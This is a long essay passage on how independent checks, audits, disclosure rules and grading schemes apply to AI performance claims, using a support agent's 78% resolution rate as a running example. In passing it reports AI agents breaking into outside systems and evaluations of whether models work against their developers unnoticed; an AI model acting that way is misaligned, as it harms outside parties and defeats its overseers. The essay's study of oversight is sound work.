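The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, which the Center for Open Science maintains for journals and research funders, come closer to covering selection. The 2025 version lists seven research practices, including registering a study in advance and sharing its data and code. A journal can require each practice at one of three levels. At the lowest level, researchers disclose whether they did it. At the second, they share the material and cite it. At the highest, an independent party certifies that they shared it.

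The word "certified" could mislead a hurried reader, because certification at this level concerns whether the researchers shared their data properly, not whether anyone has confirmed the result. TOP covers confirmation under two separate verification practices. For computational reproducibility, an independent party reruns the reported analysis on the same data and checks whether the numbers match. For results transparency, an independent party compares the final report with the registered plan to see whether the researchers left out results they didn't like.

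Results transparency is the most useful idea here for an honest builder. If the support company had registered "one version, 430 tickets, this rule" before the test, an outsider could compare that plan with the final report and check in an hour, without running the agent, that the company hadn't published the best of ten versions or stopped early. TOP also lists four kinds of study that test a claim further. These include replicating the study with new data and having several teams independently analyse the same data to see how much the answer depends on their choices.

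### What AI developers disclose

*The novelty exposed* examined 40 reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), randomly sampled from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used code library. It found copied scores in 22 of the 40. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation, and eight of the 40 had re-run the rival models under one setup.

Other information was scarcer. Four reports said the team had trained the model more than once or gave the spread between runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did either. Only one report gave the mixture of training data, the amount of text and the computing power together. Of 73 claims that a new design or training method helped, 19 came with a controlled comparison with and without it. The paper says that an untested claim may still be true and that these gaps aren't failures of honesty.

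The counts could be too high or too low, because no human has checked the coding. Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that each quotation existed. The sample also left out 80 model designs whose documentation linked no paper. Those are the least documented, so disclosure for the typical open-weight model is probably lower than these figures suggest.

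Two of the reports show that disclosure and independent checking don't always occur together. The report on the OLMoE model gave its data mixture, its 5.133 trillion training tokens and its computing power, and tested each of its four design claims with a controlled comparison. It included no third-party evaluation, so a reader could examine the model closely without knowing whether anyone else had. The report on Mistral 7B mentioned an independent human evaluation, and so counted among the eight, but it gave none of the training details, which left little for other people to examine.

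Reuel and colleagues, who scored reports on seven social impacts for detail, found the same division of labor on a larger scale. They collected 186 reports released with models and 248 later sources, of which 211 were entirely by third parties. On all seven impacts, third parties' odds of a higher detail score were about 9 to 100 times those of developers, although the estimate for the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators is uncertain because almost nobody reports on them. Under their scoring, "78% of 430" alone would get 2 out of 3 because it gives a concrete result without enough explanation of how the team got it.

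Developers also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Reports averaged 2.25 for environmental costs for models released in the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 three years later. The earlier figure covers only four models, but the team found a marked decline after the third quarter of 2023 across the whole set. One developer told them that the environment "has become a touchy subject" and that companies prefer to report nothing. So a company that used to report its results may stop when they become awkward, and readers can't tell whether it withheld a result or never ran the test.

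### The case that openness is not enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that even if developers disclosed as much as they reasonably could, this wouldn't justify trust in the most capable systems. Some details should stay confidential because publishing them would expose trade secrets or personal data, or help criminals get round a system's safeguards. Other details need expert judgement to interpret. Companies also use some systems only internally, where the public can't test them. The paper therefore proposes audits by independent experts who can see confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

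METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example of what an expert with extra access can add. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR read the report together with unpublished material from Anthropic and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still be very low. A reader with only the published report would have found it harder to judge the argument.

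The paper's enthusiasm for auditing tends to hide a drawback of private audits, which is that everyone else has to trust the auditor. When a company publishes its data, anyone can look for mistakes, including people the company would never have hired. Eisner could recalculate the Swiss trial because the team had published its averages and standard deviations. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, and several of his co-authors work at other evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. They are still right that confidentiality is a real obstacle to publishing data, even for a support company with a folder of customers' tickets.

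AVERI has since tested Google's Gemini, but neither organization published a safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the test ran on secure hardware, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's weights, the numbers that define it. AVERI alone graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report. This arrangement keeps a developer from training on the questions, which a public test can't do. But the public learned only that a test had taken place, so outsiders couldn't use it to raise or lower the grade of any claim about Gemini.

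### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts outside audits into four AI Assurance Levels. Each level shows how confident the auditor is and what the auditor had to accept without verifying.

At AAL-1, an audit of one system lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send their own questions to several versions of the model, switch its safety filters on and off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's documents and its stated policies, but they can't tell whether the company's practice matches its documents. The paper puts the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and says some recent assessments already reach AAL-1.

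An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors see some of the model's internal workings, samples of the training and testing logs, and records of decisions, and they interview staff across several departments. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to see whether it ran them as described. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers get. The audit can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in the parts that nobody sampled.

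At AAL-3, several auditors work with the company for years, can examine any system or decision, and are paid by someone other than the company. They should catch most concealment and changes that make earlier findings out of date. AAL-4 assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat, so it adds tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and physical tests of hardware. The paper compares it with verifying an arms-control treaty. Either level would cost several million dollars a year, and the paper judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible.

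None of the four levels covers a builder's own report, however good. Even AAL-1 requires an outside auditor, and the paper says that a company's internal audit department isn't independent enough to provide credible assurance. This is stricter than R-BED, which ranks internal auditors a step above the engineers who built the system. The 78% has no AAL level, rather than a low one, because the scale rates audits and the company hasn't had one.

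When nobody doubts a company's honesty, most of the benefit comes at AAL-2, the first level at which outsiders repeat the company's tests and look for results it left out. Much of the extra work at AAL-3 and AAL-4 goes into ruling out deception, which is not a concern if the company is acting in good faith. Outsiders also conduct AAL-1 audits, but these may leave the company's own figures almost entirely unchecked, because the auditors run other tests and take the company's word for much of the rest.

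The scheme is also meant only for developers of the most capable models and their claims about safety and security. It leaves out companies like this one that build on someone else's model. Few support companies would spend $1 million to confirm a resolution rate. An outsider who compared the report with a registered plan and re-scored the tickets would catch some of the same errors for far less.

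### The limits of an outside check

An outside check can also be weak. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss licensed bodies of experts that would assess whether AI systems meet set criteria. They work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation, so they too have a stake in the idea, but they spend much of the paper on what could go wrong with it.

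Kalkar and colleagues worry mainly about how evaluators are paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. An evaluator who wants repeat business from an AI company has the same incentive to give a favourable result. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluator. Evaluators would be paid for completing the agreed work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Withholding a bonus for failures addresses the opposite bias, which Sherman and Strang saw in independent evaluators of crime programmes. The fund would need legislation, and most of the bodies in the proposal don't exist yet.

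The second limit is access to information. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which used its automated system every day but relied on an outside developer for data about it, and couldn't give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely information. They propose letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding material. They also want the evaluator to record a plan before testing and justify any later change, for the same reason that researchers register their studies under TOP.

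Even a good check covers less than a reader may assume. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, not to another customer base or deployment. Confirming 78% for a clothing retailer would not show how well the same agent works for a bank. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Independent evaluators have this problem as much as builders do, and the phrase "independently verified" on a sales page doesn't solve it.

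Findings also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that one can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that certificates lapse automatically when something important changes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker that puts the average time between model releases at leading AI companies at about two months. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so customers could easily have moved to the next model before it ends. The builder can re-test every release in an afternoon. A reader may therefore have to choose between a current figure that nobody has checked and a checked figure for an older version. One compromise is for an outsider to examine the test procedure and a sample of results, and for the builder to repeat the same procedure on each new release. The later figures would still be the builder's own, but the reader would know that an outsider had found the method sound at least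 once.

### Laws that ask for outside checks

Governments have mostly accepted self-assessment. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed rules in 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Brazil. As of 30 July 2026, they found 136 provisions about testing AI or verifying claims about it, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Ninety allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, including some that allow either.

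Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and draft bills. Two of the six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law, require the company that built the model to test it. Even the EU rule, which requires adversarial testing of the models with the greatest risks, doesn't require an outsider to take part. Most provisions specify a kind of test but not what result would count as a pass. The count gives a line in a strategy document the same weight as an article of the AI Act, so it describes what governments write more than what companies have to do. The paper is also a working draft, and it leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models.

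Several American states have acted in 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues list the results as of October:

| Law | What it does | Does anyone have to get an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual third-party audits of large developers' catastrophic risks from 2028 | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate qualified verification organisations | No |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |
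| Connecticut HB 5222 | Starts a pilot with up to five approved verification organisations | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of whether such organisations would be useful | No |

Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer, since those that pass can use the finding as supporting evidence in civil cases. Two proposals in Congress would introduce assessments every six months, again for catastrophic risks from the largest developers. None of these measures would require companies to have ordinary performance claims checked, such as resolution rates or benchmark scores, though this may be a sensible way to use scarce evaluators.

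### The September pledges

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

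The arguments that followed were about the limits that Kalkar and colleagues describe. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators had published an open letter against such ties.

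Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who knew about the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over full texts, that it removes confidential information, and that evaluators can say when it has made major cuts. If a company has the right to approve reports, results can still go unpublished, as they can when it evaluates its own system.

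CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff think talking to them is dangerous.

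On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

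thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. On publication, at least, the terms are better than silence, because a reader will know roughly where the gaps are. The first assessments deal with whether models might work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, so OpenAI's published benchmark scores remain its own word unless someone else re-tests them.

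## One published figure graded under four rules

Suppose the support company publishes its 78% in one of four ways:

- as a bare number, "78% of 430 tickets"
- with the tickets, the logs and the scoring rules, after removing customers' details
- with those files and an outsider's re-run of the same version on the same tickets
- with those files and an outsider's test on new tickets from the same client.

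The outsider gets 77% both times, so the grades don't depend on a disputed result. The files show that the company drew the tickets at random from one client's queue and ran one version of the agent once. Support staff who hadn't worked on the agent scored the replies using a written rule. The files don't show whether the engineers had read any of those tickets while building the agent.

The claim to grade is that this version resolves more than 70% of the client's tickets. The scale has GRADE's four levels, from high to very low. Every figure starts at high, because a success rate doesn't need a randomised comparison group. Missing information can lower the rating to low but no further. A rating of very low means that the true rate is probably far from the published one, so a grader needs signs of an actual error to give it.

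### The four rules

Under a source-blind rule, the grade depends only on how the team designed and ran the test, as it mostly does in GRADE. A cap sets a maximum grade for any self-published result, which in this example is "low". A separate label keeps the source-blind grade and adds a note of who has checked the figure, much as R-BED does.

An open-errors rule lowers the grade by one level for each possible source of error that nobody has checked, and restores the level when someone runs a check that would have exposed the error. The rule needs a fixed list of sources, and three entries cover most of the ways an honestly reported figure can be wrong.

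| Source of error | A check that closes it |
|---|---|
| Tickets unlike the client's queue | Someone traces how the company drew them |
| Generous or mistaken scoring | Someone outside the engineering team re-scores a sample |
| Luck and tuning | Someone runs one test, planned in advance, on tickets the engineers have never seen |

The four rules give these sixteen results:

| What the company publishes | Source-blind | Cap at low | Separate label | Open errors |
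|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | Low | Low | Low, builder only | Low |
| Tickets, logs and scoring rules | High | Low | High, builder only | Moderate |
| The same files and an outside re-run | High | High | High, outside re-run | Moderate |
| The same files and an outside test on new tickets | High | High | High, outside new test | High |

All four rules give the bare number a low grade because the grader knows nothing about the tickets, the scoring or the number of versions. A university's "78% of 430" would get a low grade for the same reason. The rules also agree once an outsider has tested the system on new tickets. The argument about the source therefore matters only for the two middle rows, where a company has done more than most but nobody outside has run a new test.

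With the files, the source-blind grade is high because they describe a sound test. The open-errors grade is only moderate, even after the grader has traced the draw and re-scored a sample, because the engineers may have written instructions to suit some of the 430 tickets. It would have stayed at low if the grader had opened none of the files. Hu and Tang's gaps of 1 to 5 points, on a reused set of 256 items, give a rough idea of how much such tuning could inflate the measured rate. With a 5-point gap, the true rate would be about 73%, and the interval for sampling error would reach down to 69%, just below the claim. A careful source-blind grader might also ask about tuning, but the rule doesn't require it.

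The oddest result in the table comes from the re-run, which raises the grade under the cap from low to high because the company is no longer the only party reporting the figure. The open-errors grade doesn't change, since an agent tuned on these tickets would do just as well on them the second time. Another grader might still apply the cap, reasoning that the 78% is the company's own figure, and grade it low. Two graders could therefore end up two levels apart under the cap, even though it looks like the simplest of the four rules.

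Setting the cap at moderate would match the open-errors grade for the published files. It would also give only a moderate grade to a company that had earned a high one by locking the tickets away from its engineers.

### Hard cases

Suppose a consumer magazine tests the agent on 40 complaints from its readers' letters, has one journalist score the replies, and reports 60%. Sampling error alone gives an interval from about 45% to 75%, and the letters may be very different from the complaints in the client's queue. The magazine's conclusion that the agent falls short of 70% deserves a low grade because of the test's design. The cap gives the company's well-documented test the same grade, so a reader can't tell from the grades which to believe. The other three rules rank the company's test higher. Weak independent tests are a realistic worry, since Fazel and colleagues rated most of the independent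 studies of sentencing tools at high risk of bias.

Suppose instead that a company reports, with no further detail, that its agent resolved only 48% of 430 tickets for a travel agency. The claim is now that the agent resolves fewer than 70% of that client's tickets. Luck, tuning and generous scoring would all have inflated the figure, which makes the claim safer. With the illustrative bias used earlier (2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4), the true rate would lie between about 37% and 55%. The only open error that could overturn the claim is that the tickets might have been unusually hard, so the open-errors grade is moderate. The grade under the cap is still low, although a bad result is more believable when the company itself reports it. That reason is weaker if the company is about to launch a replacement, because a poor score for the old agent helps to sell the new one.

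The cap is hardest to apply when the company pays an outsider to run the test, because the grader has to decide whether the result counts as self-published, and the grade could be low or high depending on the answer. The open-errors rule doesn't treat payment alone as an error, but it does consider whether the company could have withheld the report. If three consultants each tested an equally good agent on 430 tickets and the company released only the best result, the published figure would be about 1.7 points too high on average. A contract that commits the company, before testing begins, to publishing the results would remove this bias.

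The separate label is also ambiguous for paid outsiders. In the repository behind Evaluation Cards, one field records the evaluator's relationship to the developer. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists the field's possible values as the developer, an independent party, or the people who contributed the record. Reuel and colleagues list the third value as "collaborative" and note that evaluators report the relationship themselves. A paid consultant might fit "independent" or "collaborative", so two people filling in the field could easily choose differently.

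One commenter in EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of feedback on that repository's format, asks how to record a case where one company made the model, the benchmark and the evaluation. The commenter suggests replacing the single label with the names of everyone involved. For the support agent, the names would show whether the company only built the agent or also chose the tickets and scored the replies.

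If the company uses the agent only on its own staff help desk, no outsider can test it, and the cap keeps the figure at low permanently. Under the open-errors rule, the figure could still reach high if an internal audit team held back tickets that the engineers never saw and scored the replies without knowing whether the agent or a person wrote them. Readers would have to trust the company that this separation held, and even an honest company can be wrong about which tickets its engineers have read. Bero's objection also applies, since no list of errors is complete. A label saying that every check was internal is most useful here, because it warns readers of errors the list may have missed.

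Finally, suppose an outsider's new test earns a high grade, and a month later the company replaces the underlying language model. The grade still holds for the old version, but nobody uses that version any more. Under any of the rules, a grader should lower the grade one level, as GRADE does for indirect evidence, until somebody tests the new version. The company can run the outsider's procedure on it in an afternoon. Under the cap, though, the company's re-test can't be graded above low, so it can't restore the lost level, even though it is the missing evidence.

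### Double counting and labels

A rule counts an error twice if it takes off one level for the flaw and another for the source that made the flaw likely. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, the protocol for a continually updated review of treatments, comes close to doing this. Its reviewers planned to apply Cochrane's revised tool to each trial and to judge a trial at high risk of "for-profit bias" if industry sponsored it or even one of its authors had an industry affiliation. If a sponsor's influence led to poor handling of missing data, the trial would have two marks against it for one problem, and even a well-run trial with industry ties would have one.

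A cap avoids this because it doesn't change a figure's grade if the study's design has already made it low. But it lowers the grades of only the better studies, which is a worse fault for anyone who wants companies to improve.

The open-errors rule can count the same problem twice if its list of errors is divided too finely. Trying ten versions, rewriting the instructions after each run and stopping after a good result all let luck affect the score. If each had its own entry, reusing the same tickets could by itself lower the grade from high to low, so luck and tuning share one entry.

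With a separate label, readers may do the double counting themselves. Someone who sees "high, builder only" may lower the grade a level for the company's interest, even though the grader has already ruled out the errors that interest would have caused. Or the reader may ignore the label. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such statements had a large impact on the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions. But *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* cites research in which readers found a trial less believable once they knew of industry ties, and reports that there is little evidence that disclosure helps readers judge.

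Some published scores for computer hardware must carry a label. MLCommons, an industry body, runs the MLPerf tests of how fast machines train and run AI models. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company to write "unverified" next to a score each time it publishes one that hasn't been through MLCommons' review. Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review, so the word may mean only that a company hasn't joined.

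AIwire (2025), a trade news site, kept the label when it reported Nvidia's figure of nearly 900,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second on one model. But it added in the same sentence that no other system had come close, so a reader could remember the record but not the label.

A label also doesn't show why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues cite the model LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test, MMLU, because of differences in the test software. Labels naming who ran each test might have led a reader to suspect someone's motives.

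### Reasons to disclose

Under the cap, a company that spends a month removing names from 430 conversations gets the same low grade as one that publishes a single number, and also risks somebody finding a mistake. The source-blind rule and the separate label reward disclosure most, raising the grade from low to high. The open-errors rule gives one level for the files and the second for a test on unseen tickets, which seems closer to what each is worth.

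Grading a bare number low, rather than very low, weakens that incentive. A company whose files would reveal a serious fault does better to withhold them and keep its low grade than to publish them and get a very low one. Grading a bare number very low would fix this, but nobody has grounds for that grade. A grade should serve the reader who relies on it, so the incentive has to come second. The problem is smaller for a company acting in good faith, which usually doesn't know about the fault.

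Outside evaluators should face the same demands. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets out reporting principles for developers, government agencies and independent researchers, while accepting that their interests and disclosure norms differ. An open-errors grader would likewise ask the consumer magazine how it chose its 40 letters.

### Agreement between graders

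The cap should produce the most consistent grades in ordinary cases, because a grader only has to check whose name is on the report. The re-run and the paid consultant are the exceptions.

The other rules depend on judgement, and graders differ. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) tested raters on 16 outcomes and found the approach reproducible, but other comparisons of experienced reviewers have found only poor to moderate agreement. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, found that agreement varied with the complexity of the evidence. A single success rate is simple evidence, which should help graders agree.

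Open-ended questions are known to cause trouble. *The judgement of biases included in the category "other bias"* examined how 768 Cochrane reviews, covering 11,369 trials, used the tool's optional category for other problems. Reviewers put many different things in it and judged them inconsistently. For some trials, the whole explanation was the word "Adequate". This is a good argument for a short, closed list of errors.

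Even a short list doesn't guarantee agreement. If two graders agreed on each of the three entries 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three only about 73% of the time. Santesso, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2016), in *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 3*, argue that such differences may not matter much if graders explain their reasons, because readers can then decide whether they agree. The open-errors rule suits this well because two graders who reach moderate and low can find the entry they disagree on, whereas two source-blind graders may only have different impressions of the same test.

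### Who would favour each rule

Researchers who review many studies would probably choose the source-blind rule, since it lets them ask the same questions of every study. So would companies with strong research teams, which can earn a high grade without giving outsiders access.

A procurement office with two hundred bids and nobody to read the logs has a fair case for the cap, because it needs a quick rule that bidders can't argue with and may accept treating some careful companies unfairly. The best justification for the cap is Bero's argument about hidden bias, although she wanted an extra item in Cochrane's tool, not a cap on the grade.

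The separate label suits large databases such as Evaluation Cards, where nobody could judge every result by hand. Reuel and colleagues assign no letter grades or pass marks in that database. Sterne would be close to this position too. He wanted Cochrane reviews to display and comment on conflicts of interest as standard, and called a company's dominance of the evidence "vital contextual information".

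The open-errors rule suits a client about to sign a contract for one agent, because it lists what the client still needs to find out. Companies might like it for the same reason. It takes the most work, perhaps a day or two per figure if the grader re-scores tickets, and its value depends on the quality of the list. It is the best of the four rules for a decision that rests on one figure, with the source label printed beside the grade to cover what the list leaves out.

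### A grade note

A note has to give the reason for a lower grade without accusing the company of anything. For the bare number, it could read:

We rate the claim that this version resolves more than 70% of the client's tickets as low certainty. The company measured the figure itself, and we found no outside checks. We lowered the grade two levels because we could not see how the company chose the tickets, what it counted as resolved, or how many versions it tried. A test on unseen tickets could raise the grade.

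The claim comes first because the grade belongs to it, and not to the company or the agent.

"Measured by: the company" is a plain fact in its own field, separate from the reasons for the grade. Santesso and colleagues consider "Open-label study; not downgraded for this" uninformative because it names a feature of a trial (people knew who was getting which treatment) without explaining why it did or didn't affect the result. They prefer a version that explains how blinded assessors protected the trial from bias. "Downgraded because the company ran the test" has the same fault, and it is also the wording most likely to sound like an accusation.

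"None found" describes the grader's search. An outside check may exist that the grader missed, and the company can point to it.

"We lowered the grade two levels" makes clear that the graders made the judgement and how large it was. Cochrane's *Guidance for better SoF Table explanations and judgments* gives review authors the same advice. It suggests that stating the number of levels may be useful but warns against sounding formulaic.

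"We could not see" describes a limit on what the graders know. "The company failed to disclose" would often be just as accurate, but it suggests that the company was hiding something, when perhaps nobody asked. MLCommons is similarly careful in its footnote for comparisons between reviewed and unreviewed scores, which says only that unverified results "may use" methods inconsistent with its rules.

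The three items after "because" are mistakes that any team could make, including one at a university. They are also specific enough for the company to answer. If it publishes the files, the reason can be shortened to "We lowered the grade one level because the engineers may have seen some of these tickets while building the agent."

From the last sentence, the company can learn how to improve the grade, and a client can learn which test to ask for. That sentence makes the reason slightly longer than the two printed lines that Santesso and colleagues recommend. If space is short, the list of unknowns should stay, because without it a reader would see only the company's name beside a low grade.
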